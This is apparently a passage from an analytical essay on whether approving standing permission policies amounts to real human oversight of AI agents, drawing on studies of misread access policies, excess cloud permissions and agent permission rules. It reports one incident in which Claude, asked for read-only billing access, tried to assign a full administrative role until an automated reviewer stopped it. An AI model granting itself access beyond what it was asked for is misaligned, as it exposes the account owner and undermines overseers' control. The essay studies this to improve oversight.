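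AP2 describes a signed basket and a signed set of limits as two forms of human authorisation for the same action. This is reasonable if the purpose is to prove to a merchant or bank that the user gave permission. Agency law has a similar idea called apparent authority, under which a principal can be bound when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent had authority. A merchant who sees a valid mandate cannot know that this user would have hated the back row, but the merchant's reasonable belief does not mean that the user approved those seats.

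The first version of AP2's guide to disputes covers a wrong item that the user approved in the finished basket and a wrong item that the agent bought in violation of the intent mandate. It doesn't cover a purchase that meets every signed limit but still isn't what the user wanted. A user who complains about such a purchase could look like a customer who falsely reports fraud to get a refund, which the guide does cover, because the evidence against that customer is also a signed mandate.

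Asking the user to approve the basket would have revealed the bad seats if the user had looked. The guide's example of a wrong item in an approved basket is a pair of blue shoes bought instead of red, so AP2's designers clearly expect some users to sign without checking. AP2 also lets the merchant, who profits if the sale goes ahead, decide when to call an absent user back. According to AP2, merchants may weigh lost sales against returns and dissatisfied customers when making that decision.

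### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in recruitment and in the safety components of regulated products. The requirement would usually cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that deletes old logs.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Approving a policy and then ignoring the agent would be hard to reconcile with this wording, because all the human judgement would come before the agent acted. The Commission's summary adds that people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. A standing policy alone provides none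 of these abilities, but a company could combine it with activity logs, alerts and a way to stop the agent.

Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve every action. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Lawmakers could have extended that rule to every high-risk system if they had wanted a person to check each decision. The most natural reading is that a standing policy can form part of the required oversight but cannot replace supervision while the system is running.

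Companies have some time before they need to act on that reading, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act to delay its high-risk rules. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the oversight duties themselves have not changed.

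One reason for the delay was a lack of official technical standards. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so a company could not yet use an official oversight standard to show that its approval process was sufficient.

### Answering for what nobody foresaw

A defender of standing policies can accept much of this and reply that all delegation works by rules. A shop owner gives a manager a spending limit and does not approve each purchase. If real approval required the owner to consider every purchase under every description, nobody could delegate anything. The owner would normally say that the limit authorised the manager's purchases, including products that did not exist when the owner set it.

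The law also holds people answerable for outcomes they never foresaw. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an employer is liable for wrongful harm that an employee causes within the scope of employment. Suppose a delivery company tells its drivers to obey the speed limit, and one of them carelessly hits a cyclist during a delivery. The company may have to pay, even though it never approved the collision. It would not face this kind of liability if the driver had been on a purely personal errand. By the same reasoning, a company could be answerable for what its agent deletes under an approved rule, even if no one there expected the deletion.

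This is a good reason to hold approvers responsible, but someone can be responsible for an action without having overseen it. The delivery company would be just as liable if it had never supervised its drivers. Liability gives the company a reason to write careful rules and gives the cyclist someone to claim from, but it does not show that anyone judged the driver's actions, or judged them well. Even explicit approval can be a poor safeguard. In one experiment, a person had approved most of the agents' overreach.

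Comparing an agent to a human manager also overlooks how much the manager contributes. If she spends the shop's money on a sofa for her own home, she may stay within her spending limit, but she breaks her duty not to use the owner's property for herself. The owner doesn't need to write a separate rule against this. People who delegate to other people can keep their rules short because they expect those people to respect each rule's purpose and to ask when they are unsure.

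IAM only checks whether a request matches the policy. The agent or an automated reviewer has to judge whether the request also fits the purpose of the storage rule, so the approver depends on that model's interpretation of the task as well as on the rule. For example, the rule allows the agent to delete last week's payment log, even though the job was to delete logs more than a year old. The log is kept only if one of the models applies that limit.

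## What a policy says and what it permits

Treating policy approval as oversight assumes that the approver knows what the policy permits. Because rules interact, a person who understands every rule separately can still be wrong about which actions will run. This can happen even with a policy short enough to read in a minute, as many are.

### How rules combine

The permitted set has an exact definition. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, define the requests that an AWS policy permits. In plain words, their formula is:

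```text
permitted(policy) = every request such that
                    at least one rule allows it, and
                    no rule denies it
```

AWS refuses a request that no rule mentions, because a request needs a rule that allows it. It also refuses a request that one rule allows and another denies.

Suppose the storage company allows its agent to delete anything in `logs-*` and denies deletion in `logs-payments`. The permitted set is every request the allow rule covers, except those the deny rule also covers. It includes requests to delete files that don't exist yet, because the definition covers every possible request. For most policies the set is far too large to list, and in theory it can be infinite.

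The definition also determines how much a reader can learn from one rule. If a deny rule covers a file, the agent cannot delete that file, whatever else the policy contains. An allow rule is less conclusive, because a deny rule elsewhere may cancel it. If no deny rule covers an action, the reader has to check every allow rule before concluding that the agent cannot take it.

### The musician's policy

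Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who keeps files in Amazon's storage and wants to make some songs public. The musician starts with two statements, one allowing everyone to read every file and one denying everyone every file. The denial wins, so nobody can read anything. The musician then changes the deny statement to cover every file except those on a list, using the AWS term `NotResource`. With the resource names shortened, the policy is now:

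```json
[
  { "Effect": "Allow", "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": "*" },

  { "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "NotResource": ["mp3s/A1/*.mp3", "lyrics/A1/*.txt"] }
]
```

To find out what is public, a reader has to test each file against both statements:

| File | Allow statement covers it | Deny statement covers it | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
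| `mp3s/A1/single.mp3` | yes | no | yes |
| `lyrics/A1/single.txt` | yes | no | yes |
| `mp3s/A2/single.mp3` | yes | yes | no |
| `mp3s/A1/drafts/unfinished.mp3` | yes | no | yes |

The unfinished song is public because the asterisk matches any text, including the name of a folder inside `A1`.

Reading this policy line by line is misleading. The allow statement looks alarming because by itself it would publish everything. A reader who misses the "Not" in the deny statement will take its list for the forbidden files. Even read correctly, the deny statement doesn't grant access to the listed files. It only exempts them from a prohibition. They are public because the allow statement covers them and the deny statement doesn't, which a reader can see only by reading the two statements together.

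Later edits can go wrong in the same way. Adding a name to the list in the deny statement publishes a file, and deleting the statement publishes everything. A single allow statement with the same two patterns would permit the same requests and be much easier to read. The longer version's one advantage is that its deny statement would also block access that another policy grants.

### Overlapping permissions

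When allow rules overlap, removing one may change nothing. Suppose one rule lets the storage agent delete `logs-web` and another lets it delete `logs-*`. The company decides to keep its web logs, so someone removes the `logs-web` rule. The agent can still delete web logs, because `logs-*` covers them too. To stop it, the company has to remove or narrow every allow rule that covers those logs, or add a deny rule.

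The same problem arises in AC4A, a permission system for AI agents (Sharma and Grossman, 2026). If an agent can already read a user's calendar for 2026 and the user tries to add permission for October, the system flags the addition as redundant. But if the user grants October first and the whole year later, both permissions stay on the list. A user who then removes the October permission might think that month is private again, but the agent can still read it under the permission for the year.

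Sharma and Grossman leave users to manage such overlaps. Their system records which permission allowed each access, so a user who checks the log could find the one they overlooked, but only after the agent has read the calendar.

### Forty-one people read two policies

Vatsa and colleagues also tested how well people work out what a policy permits from its text. They recruited 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers, who rated their experience with AWS and its permissions at about 3 out of 5. The participants acted as security auditors and answered each question from the policy's raw text, then again with a summary a program had computed from the policy's logic.

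One task used a policy with several restrictive statements and one wildcard statement that allowed access to every storage bucket. Participants had to list all the paths the policy allowed and give an example of one outside the reports bucket. In the other task, they compared two versions of a policy and listed which paths had become accessible and which had become inaccessible. The versions looked different but permitted the same requests, so the correct answer to both questions was "none".

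| Question | Correct from the policy text | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List every allowed path | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Give an allowed path outside the reports bucket | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| List the paths that became accessible | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| List the paths that lost access | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The audit result is the more worrying one for policy approval. Sixteen people who were looking for problems could not correctly describe a policy that opened every bucket. More people could name one exposed path than could state the full exposure, so some had noticed a problem without realising how large it was. Participants weren't just clicking through, since they spent an average of almost two and a half minutes on the audit, far longer than most people would give a permission prompt.

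In the comparison task, people typically reported changes that did not exist. A false alarm wastes time but doesn't expose any files. Still, someone who cannot tell a harmless rewording from a real change would have trouble checking an agent's proposed edit to its own rules.

People with the summary could list the allowed paths almost by copying it, so their perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Giving an example takes a further step, and six people with the summary still got it wrong. The improvement on that question was small and could be due to chance.

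Everyone saw the raw text before the summary, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same policy twice. Vatsa and colleagues chose this order because the summary reveals the answer. They estimated the effect of repetition from the question about a path outside the reports bucket, where 12 people were wrong at first and the number of correct answers then rose by six. They assumed that repetition caused the entire rise, which means that it corrects half of all errors. At that rate, repetition alone would have produced about 33, 29.5 and 28.5 correct answers on the other three questions, but the actual numbers were 41, 39 and 38. Repetition would have had to correct at least 88% of the errors on each of these questions to produce those results.

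This is a useful check but not a strict limit, because people may correct themselves more easily on one question than on another. Vatsa and colleagues could have avoided the problem by giving half the participants the raw text and the rest the summary. The order doesn't affect the raw-text scores, though, which are the ones that bear on whether approvers understand what they read. Those scores still call for caution because the researchers designed both policies to trip people up, so the 61% does not show how often people misread ordinary policies.

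### Stated and effective permissions

Researchers had found similar errors years earlier with file permissions in Windows XP. A Windows user can get access through a rule that names them or a group they belong to. Their effective permissions combine all these rules, but the main permissions window listed the rules for only one user or group at a time.

A user's own entry in a policy may not show all the access that the user has. *Expandable Grids*, a page from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, gives the example of a user called wesley. He can change a file because he belongs to a group with that permission, although his own entry appears to let him only read it.

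The window could also show access that a user did not have. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, asked people to give a user called Jana access to a file. Many added a rule allowing her to read and change it, saw the rule appear, and assumed they had finished. But Jana also belonged to a group with a deny rule for that file, and the deny rule took precedence. Seeing her effective permissions in Windows took three more clicks.

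The researchers' alternative was the Expandable Grid, a table with users along the top and files down the side. A green square means that a user has access and a red one means that they don't, after the software has taken every rule into account. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008), in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, compared it with the Windows interface in a study of 36 people. Bauer (2009), in *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep*, gives the accuracy figures, including these for small policies:

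| Task | Expandable Grid | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| View permissions, simple | 89% | 56% |
| View permissions, complex | 94% | 17% |
| Change permissions, simple | 89% | 94% |
| Resolve a conflict between rules, complex | 89% | 0% |

The Grid made no real difference to simple changes, but it helped greatly when people had to work out how several rules combined. But its designers had also changed the system so that the most recent rule took precedence in a conflict. Participants using the Grid therefore had both a clearer display and a system that was easier to correct.

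Reeder, Bauer and their colleagues ran the 2009 study to separate the two effects. They gave 54 novices either the ordinary Windows interface, the Grid with Windows's method of resolving conflicts, or the Grid with a method that usually applies the more specific rule. Changing the method made a large difference even when the display stayed the same, and no method was best for every task. Much of the Grid's lead on conflicts may therefore have come from the new method. That explanation is less convincing for the viewing tasks, where people only had to check who had access.

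The same rules can also permit different actions depending on how a system resolves conflicts between them. In AWS and Claude Code, a rule that denies all deletion overrides one that allows it in `logs-*`, but in a system where the more specific rule takes precedence, the agent could delete logs. An approver who knows one system well could therefore misread the same rules in another.

### Permissions on Android

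People can also misunderstand a single permission, or never read it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel.

In the laboratory, the researchers watched people install an app on their own phones. Of the 24 people they counted, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten didn't know it was there. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

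Three of the ten users who knew about the permission list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed such a list, so users saw one almost every time they installed an app. Approving permissions in advance can therefore become as automatic as approving single actions if the requests come often enough.

The survey also asked what particular permissions allowed an app to do. An answer counted as correct only if the person chose every correct option and no wrong ones. Only 21% of answers met that standard, and only eight of 302 people (2.6%) answered all three of their questions correctly. More than half of the answers included at least one correct option. Many people therefore knew roughly what a permission concerned but not how far it extended.

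One permission let an app call phone numbers directly, and Android listed it under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of people correctly answered that the app could place calls, but nearly as many thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. Overall, people who said they had read the permissions when they last installed an app got 30% of their answers right, compared with 19% for the others.

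Even the researchers misjudged one permission. They wrote a question assuming that the camera permission covered only taking new pictures and videos, and that an app needed a further permission to touch existing photos. They later discovered that any app could view or change the photo library without any permission. A user who understood every item on the list would still have underestimated what an app could do.

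Permission systems for agents can have similar gaps. When an agent uses a web browser, Sharma and Grossman's system hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see, but only if someone has listed those parts in a configuration file. Everything else stays visible. This is practical because most of a page is harmless content such as headings and menus, but an agent with no permissions may still see private information. Permission labels can also mislead. In their example calendar, the "write" permission lets an agent delete events as well as change them.

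The Android figures are weak evidence of how often developers skip reading a policy. Android users choosing a free app had little reason to study its permissions, and a developer may take more care over an agent that can delete a database. The errors about scope are more relevant because people made them while answering direct questions about what a permission allowed.

### Whether experts do better

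An experienced administrator should read policies better than a phone user or a student, and the Windows studies probably understate how well administrators can do. In *Visualization*, a set of university course slides, Endert (2009) criticises the 2008 Grid study for testing engineering undergraduates with no system administration experience. The 54 people in the follow-up were also novices, with ten minutes of training. Vatsa and colleagues' participants knew more and still made many errors, but they were not specialists either. None of these studies compared experts and novices on the same policies, so they cannot show how much expertise helps.

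The evidence on professionals comes mostly from failures. *SoK* (Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello, 2023), a review of 49 publications on tools for writing access policies, describes a 2023 case at Microsoft. Researchers had shared a link to let the public download AI models and code from one storage area, but the administrator had accidentally given the link full access to the whole storage account. The link exposed 38 terabytes of data, including passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, and anyone who had it could change the data as well as read it.

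Such cases show that professionals make serious mistakes, but not how often, because nobody reports the policies that administrators got right. Jayasundara and colleagues blame repetitive manual work and poorly designed tools. For instance, an administrator who wants to let Bob use a computer only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. may leave out the condition and give him access all day if the tool can't express times. The storage rule lost its "more than a year old" limit in the same way, and knowing the policy language well would not have prevented it.

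Experts may gain more from testing policies than from reading them closely. AWS offers tools that check whether a policy allows a particular request. An administrator can use them to find out for certain whether a policy allows someone to delete last week's payment log, but only if the administrator thinks to test that request. Many developers who write rules for coding agents may also lack special training in access control.

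### When a model explains the policy

An approver who finds a policy hard to read can ask a language model to explain it. Some systems have this built in. AC4A, for example, can turn a user's plain-language request into a formal permission and display the active permissions as ordinary sentences. The approver then depends on the model interpreting the policy correctly.

Vatsa and colleagues tested that understanding on nearly 600 AWS policies, made up of 41 originals from user forums and altered versions of them. A model had to explain each policy fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. In a fresh session, the same model rebuilt the policy from the explanation and then explained the rebuilt version. Software checked whether the original and rebuilt policies permitted the same requests, and the researchers measured how similar the two explanations were in meaning. The model also had to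 predict the outcome of 20 requests for each policy, ten that the policy allowed and ten that it denied.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave explanations that were 91% to 96% similar. But they predicted only 59% to 68% of the outcomes correctly, where guessing would give 50%. xAI's Grok 3 did best, with 68%. A Claude model in the same test gave consistent explanations but often failed to rebuild an equivalent policy.

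Similar explanations are not necessarily accurate, because a model can make the same mistake twice. When Grok 3 rebuilt policies from its explanations, it produced an equivalent policy 94% of the time, so the explanations must usually have contained everything important in the original. Yet it was wrong about almost a third of the individual requests, so it could restate the rules much better than it could apply them. Even with an accurate paraphrase of the musician's policy, the approver would still have to work out that the unfinished song is public.

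Grok 3 dates from early 2025, and newer models reason much better, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. But models in the study that explained policies consistently were often wrong about what those policies allowed, so approvers still have reason not to judge an explanation by how clear and coherent it sounds.

The risk is greater when the model also drafted the policy. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a request to let developers read project files. The files are all in `project-data/`, but a model might write a rule for `project-*`, which would also cover anything else whose name starts with "project-". If the approver then asks what the rule does, "it lets developers read project files" sounds right for both this rule and one limited to `project-data/`.

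## Permissions granted beyond what the work needs

An approver can understand a policy perfectly and still approve too much. For policy approval to count as oversight, the policy must also permit little that the work does not need. Researchers test this by subtracting what a program requires from what its policy grants:

```text
excess permission = permissions granted − permissions required
```

Anyone can tell what a policy grants by reading it and expanding its wildcards into the actions they cover. It is harder to determine which permissions the work requires, and the size of the excess a study finds depends heavily on how it determines them.

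### A task list with 30 permissions

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Overprivilege Analysis of Security Policies in Serverless Cloud Applications*, give the example of a serverless application for managing a task list. In a serverless application, the developer supplies short programs called functions, and the cloud provider runs each one when a request arrives. This application has separate functions to create a task, list all tasks, fetch a task, update a task and delete a task, and all five use the same database table.

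The developer wrote one policy for all five functions. It grants each function six database permissions, 30 in total. Each function makes only one kind of request to the database, so it needs one permission. The developer could remove the other 25, or 83%, without breaking anything.

Someone reading this policy would probably not object to it. It has no wildcards, it covers a single table, and a task list application has to create, read, change and delete tasks. The application has no use for one of the six permissions. The rest of the excess comes from giving all six to every function, so the function that lists tasks can also delete them. An attacker who took control of that function through a flaw in its code could erase every record.

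The size of the excess also depends on what is counted. Yeboah-Duako and Datta count operations, so their method would find no excess in the storage rule `logs-*`, which grants only deletion, an operation the agent needs. If files are counted instead, and the website has written one log a day for two years, the rule covers 730 web logs when the job needs only about half of them.

### 789 serverless applications

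To find out how common excess permissions are, Yeboah-Duako and Datta collected public GitHub projects in October 2025. They kept those with at least ten stars that used the Serverless Framework, a tool that can store an application's permissions in a file alongside its code. They excluded applications that ran on cloud providers other than AWS, used less common programming languages or had no policy, and those their software could not process. This left 789 applications with 1,293 functions.

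Their program, PrivLess, works out which permissions each function needs without running it. It traces the requests to cloud services that the function's code can make, including those in other files the code relies on. It then looks up the permission each request requires in a catalogue compiled from AWS's software and documentation. For example, reading the current version of a stored file requires a different permission from reading a specific older version.

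PrivLess then removes from the resulting list any permission that the developer's policy does not grant, because it assumes that the application already works. It also adds granted permissions that the tracing may have missed. It adds one if the function uses the service that the permission covers, no other function in the application visibly needs the permission, and the permission fits the function's pattern of reading or writing. PrivLess counts every other permission in the policy as excess.

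PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 of 789 applications (47.7%). Across all 789, developers had granted 538,390 permissions, counting every action that a wildcard covers, and PrivLess found that 1,896 were needed. By that count, 99.65% of the permissions could be removed. The paper's introduction gives averages of 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 needed, while its results give 683.37 and 2.40 per application. The introduction's averages are probably per function, since dividing the totals by the number of functions gives about 416 and 1.5.

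Wildcards and shared policies both came with far more permissions:

| Applications | Number | Average permissions granted | Possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wildcards in the permitted operations | 184 | 2,878 | 99% |
| Without such wildcards | 605 | 15 | 62% |
| One policy shared by all functions | 699 | 739 | 74% |
| A separate policy for each function | 52 | 23 | 41% |

A code-sharing site in the study shows how wildcards in a shared policy produce such large numbers. The developer used just two wildcards, `s3:*` and `rekognition:*`, to give each of the site's ten functions all 229 operations of Amazon's storage service and all 76 operations of an image-recognition service. Only the function that uploads images needs either service, and it needs one operation from each. The policy also grants six database permissions, so each function holds 311 permissions and the application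 holds 3,110.

On average, shared policies granted 95.94 times what the functions needed, compared with 3.60 times for separate policies. Sharing a policy probably causes some of this gap, as it does in the task-list application, but developers who write separate policies may also be more careful. The possible reductions, 74% for shared policies and 41% for separate ones, differ much less because a reduction cannot exceed 100%, while a few enormous grants can push an average ratio very high.

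### Why the averages mislead

The 184 applications with wildcards hold about 98% of all the permissions in the study, so few applications are close to the average of 683. The medians are more informative. Applications were granted a median of nine permissions and needed a median of one. These medians come from separate rankings, so they do not describe a single application, and slightly more than half of the applications had no measured excess.

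The study also counts permissions granted and permissions needed in different ways. One of its detailed cases is a photo-management application with 18 functions that share a policy of 29 permissions. PrivLess found that no function uses the seven permissions for image recognition, which leaves 22. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report this as a fall from 522 permissions to 22, or 95.8%. The 522 counts each permission once for every function, but the 22 counts each permission only once. PrivLess would let all 18 functions keep the 22 permissions, so counting both totals per function gives a fall from 522 to 396, or 24%.

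If the totals for the whole study mix the two counts in the same way, 99.65% is too high. The error would matter less for applications with broad wildcards, because a function that holds 311 permissions and needs two has many unnecessary ones however you count them.

Tracing code can also miss permissions that a function needs, which makes the excess look larger. Some services act on a function's behalf without any request in its code, such as when the platform writes a log. PrivLess restores such a permission only if it detects the function using the same service in another way. In one application, it removed two permissions for recording performance data because no code used them, though the platform could have been using them in the background.

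The study's main measure misses other excess because it counts operations without considering how many files or tables each one can reach. A function that needs to read one storage area but can read all of them would have no excess by this measure. Wildcards appeared in the resource part of a policy in 630 of the 789 applications, and in 354 of them at least one rule covered every resource in the account.

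The 47.7% estimate covers only public projects built with one tool, and it could be far from the figure for the private systems in which most companies would run an agent. People publish code on GitHub to teach, experiment and give others a starting point, and the task-list application is itself a standard starter project. Companies may tighten a template's permissions before using it, or add to them for years afterwards.

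### Unused permissions inside companies

Data on companies usually come from firms that sell tools for managing access. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the data-security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of the permissions they held.

Much of the other 96% belonged to people who took no action in the application. In most applications, only four workers in 100 took any action during the 90 days. Among people who used at least one permission, 83% of permissions went unused, which is a better measure of how far access exceeds what active users need.

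Oso counts a permission as fully used if the person used it once, so someone who opens one document out of 1,000 counts as having fully used their permission to read documents. By a separate measure, workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. Oso says its data come from companies that already invest in managing access, so other companies may have more excess permissions. Both firms also benefit if people think the problem is large.

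Older figures for cloud accounts are similar. Microsoft (2021) found in risk assessments at more than 150 organisations that over 90% of identities (the users and programs with access) used less than 5% of their permissions. A later edition, Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, found that 1% of granted permissions were in use. Microsoft also sells access management.

Some permissions are necessary even though they are rarely used. An accountant may need some records only at the end of the year, and an engineer may need emergency access that they hope never to use. If the storage agent deleted old logs once a year, a 90-day measurement would usually count its delete permission as unused. Tracing code avoids this error because it includes steps that rarely run, but it can miss requests that logs would record. Both methods find large excesses, so neither error is likely to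 explain all of the excess, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Why rules end up too wide

If a rule is too narrow to let the storage agent delete a log, the job stops and someone complains. But a rule that is too wide lets every job finish, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. Shen, Shan and Zhou observe in *Multiview* that users tell administrators when a system denies them access but rarely notice or complain when they have too much.

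In one example, based on a real case, a student called Alice is volunteering to help with a university's 2021 applications, but the web server denies her access because only staff can open the applications folder. An administrator could write a new rule for the 2021 folder alone. It is easier to give her access to the applications for every year, or to add her to the staff group, which may give her access to other folders as well. All three changes resolve Alice's complaint, and none produces an error message.

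Administrators often fix access problems by granting more access than the user needs. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined cases from online forums and mailing lists and, according to Shen and colleagues, found that 38.1% of the problems ended with a change that granted too much. Many of these changes came from administrators loosening one setting after another until the user could get in. People tend to ask strangers for help with hard problems, so the share may be lower for everyday requests.

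Poor error messages are part of the reason administrators grant more access than needed. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou tested 32 administrators on six real access problems. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes when they saw the software's original messages, which often said little more than "permission denied", but only one when the messages gave more detail, such as which setting had blocked the request. So most of the insecure fixes happened because people did not know what to change, and better information was enough to prevent them. However, the participants were working on a study, and an administrator under pressure from a manager might still choose the quickest fix.

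Mistakes of this kind can last for years. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) reports that excess permissions often go unnoticed until someone reviews them, hired attackers find them or a real attacker uses them. In one case, an administrator tried to keep database copies off the public web by blocking files whose names ended in `.sql`. The website kept working normally, but one copy was compressed and ended in `.sql.gz`, so anyone could download it and the account details in it.

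Xiang and colleagues tested 193 publicly available set-ups of common web applications and found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of them. One was in a package with more than ten million downloads. Wide use had evidently not exposed the mistake, perhaps because the people who installed the package saw it working and had no reason to examine its access rules.

Firewalls, which exist to restrict the traffic entering and leaving a network, have the same weakness. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) checked 84 sets of firewall rules from 2003 to 2005 for 36 well-known errors. Over 60% let some part of the network send any kind of traffic to any destination, and 42% let outsiders reach Microsoft file-sharing services that computer worms commonly attacked.

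More complex rule sets had more errors. For one of the two brands he studied, Wool's measure of complexity is roughly the number of lines in the configuration. A tenfold increase in complexity came with about eight more of the 36 errors. This does not prove that complexity confuses administrators, because a longer list of rules also has more places for errors. On the same brand, an administrator who forgot to specify the port number, which identifies the service a rule applies to, opened every port.

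The firewalls in Wool's study belonged to organisations that were buying software to audit them, in some cases because they had lost control of the firewall rules. His percentages therefore probably overstate the problem in firewalls of that period, and they are weak evidence about firewalls today. The errors arose because users have no reason to complain when a firewall lets too much through, and that is still true.

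### The Capital One breach

In 2019, an attacker took data from about 106 million customer records at the American bank Capital One. *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) reports that a misconfigured firewall in front of a web application let the attacker obtain the AWS credentials of a role attached to a server, and that the attacker then used that role to retrieve the data. The bank later paid a fine of around $80 million.

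Yeboah-Duako and Datta point to a wildcard in the permissions, which exposed more than 700 storage areas. A server that screens web traffic has no obvious need to read customer records in hundreds of places. The attacker got in through a firewall error, but a narrower role for the server could have exposed far less.

Before the attack, the excess permission would have caused no visible fault. The server could do its job, and AWS would have allowed a request to read customer data because the policy permitted it. Whoever approved the role may well have thought only about what the server was supposed to do, but the approval also covered everything an intruder could do with the server's credentials.

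Capital One's breach was unusually large, but many organisations blame the same weakness for their breaches. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity Security* cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach named excessive permissions as a cause.

### Allow rules that permit almost anything

Users of coding agents have the same reasons to write wide rules. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, which are programs that run code. One such rule, `Bash(python:*)`, permits any command that starts with `python`.

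Anthropic calls these interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing every command. The agent can write a Python program that deletes files, sends data to a website or starts other programs, and then run it under the rule. A deny rule for the usual delete command would not block the deletion, because the harness checks only the command, which starts with `python`. If the user just wanted to stop answering prompts about one test script, a rule allowing `python` followed by that script's name would have been enough.

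Anthropic does not say what the 5% and 43% are shares of. The most natural reading is all active command-line users, in which case about 97% of those who had written an allow rule had at least one that permitted nearly anything. If they are shares of the people who had written rules, about half of them did. Both percentages count users, not rules, so the 43% includes someone with twenty narrow rules and one for Python, but that one rule is enough to make the narrow ones pointless.

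Even with these rules in place, a sandbox or a cloud policy may block what the Python program attempts. Claude Code also suspends such rules in auto mode and restores them when the user switches to another mode. The figures show that many people who write policies for agents allow more commands than the work needs, but they do not show how often an agent did harm under a broad rule.

Agents that use a person's accounts receive excess permissions without anyone writing a rule. According to Oso, most companies let agents inherit the permissions of the people they work for. An employee may never open nine-tenths of the sensitive records they can reach, for lack of time or interest, but an agent could read all of them quickly. Oso expects this to turn unused permissions into active risks, which is plausible, but its data cover only human workers.

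### Read-only billing access

Agents can also create excess permissions themselves. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automated reviewer detected the mismatch and stopped the action.

The administrative role includes the power to read bills, so whoever received it could have opened the billing page and seen no sign of a problem. A role that was too narrow would have caused an error and a second request. An agent that judges its work by whether the requested access works therefore has the same reason as a hurried administrator to choose the wider role. This is only one possible explanation, since Anthropic does not say why Claude chose the administrative role.

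Anthropic published the case as one of three successes for its automated reviewer, and a single selected incident cannot show how often agents do this. It does show how far permissions can exceed the need, even when the need is clear. The person had said what the access was for and that it should be read-only. If they had approved the role by name without knowing what it included, they would have granted access to the entire account.

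### When nobody knows what the agent will need

These comparisons all assume that the work needs a definite set of permissions. That is reasonable for a serverless function, whose code stays the same until a developer changes it, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. A developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test cannot know in advance whether it will have to edit one line, install a library or change the database. On this view, a developer applying least privilege has no fixed set of permissions to aim for, and can judge only in hindsight which ones were excessive.

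A policy that allows only the steps someone predicted will send every unexpected step to a person for approval, which brings back approval fatigue. A developer who cannot predict which scripts the agent will write may be sensible to allow `python *`, accepting broader permissions in return for fewer approval requests.

One answer is to learn from experience which permissions an agent needs. Oso recommends starting agents with read-only access, logging every action and using the logs to decide which permissions to add. This works best for an agent that repeats similar jobs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta warn that logs miss steps a program could take but has not taken yet, and an agent given a new kind of task will often take such steps. Logs also include actions the agent did not need to take. If Claude had received the administrative role and used it to read the bills, a careless reviewer could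 have seen the role in the log and concluded that the work required it.

A developer who is unsure which actions to permit can also use an ask rule. The developer allows the actions that the agent will almost certainly need, denies those that no version of the task could justify, and has the agent ask about the rest. This helps only if there are few enough requests for a person to read each one carefully. Ask rules are also unavailable in the cloud account itself, where an IAM policy can only allow or deny.

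Approvers can also be stricter about the permissions that could do the most damage. Oso advises restricting changes, deletions and exports first and treating read-only access as a lower priority. This order makes sense for preventing accidents, since reading a file does not destroy it. But the Capital One attacker did major damage by reading data, so broad read access is safe only if the data are not sensitive or the agent cannot send them elsewhere.

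The objection is right that no one can specify exactly what an open-ended task needs. Some permissions are still clearly unnecessary. Reading a bill, for example, never requires control of the whole account. Uncertainty may justify granting less clear-cut permissions, but approving the policy still doesn't mean that anyone has judged each action it permits. The developer who allows `python *` is relying on the agent to run only sensible programs. Nobody can check that a policy permits little more than the agent needs without knowing what the agent will need.

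In many jobs, though, the needs are known and the policy still allows more than they require. The storage company wants to delete logs more than a year old, and each file's name includes its date. In December 2026 the company could allow deletion only in `logs-*/2024-*`, which covers the logs from 2024, and add another year each January. If someone forgot the January change, the agent's next clean-up would fail and the company would soon find out. The rule for `logs-*` needs no yearly update, but it would also let the agent delete last week's payments without raising an error.

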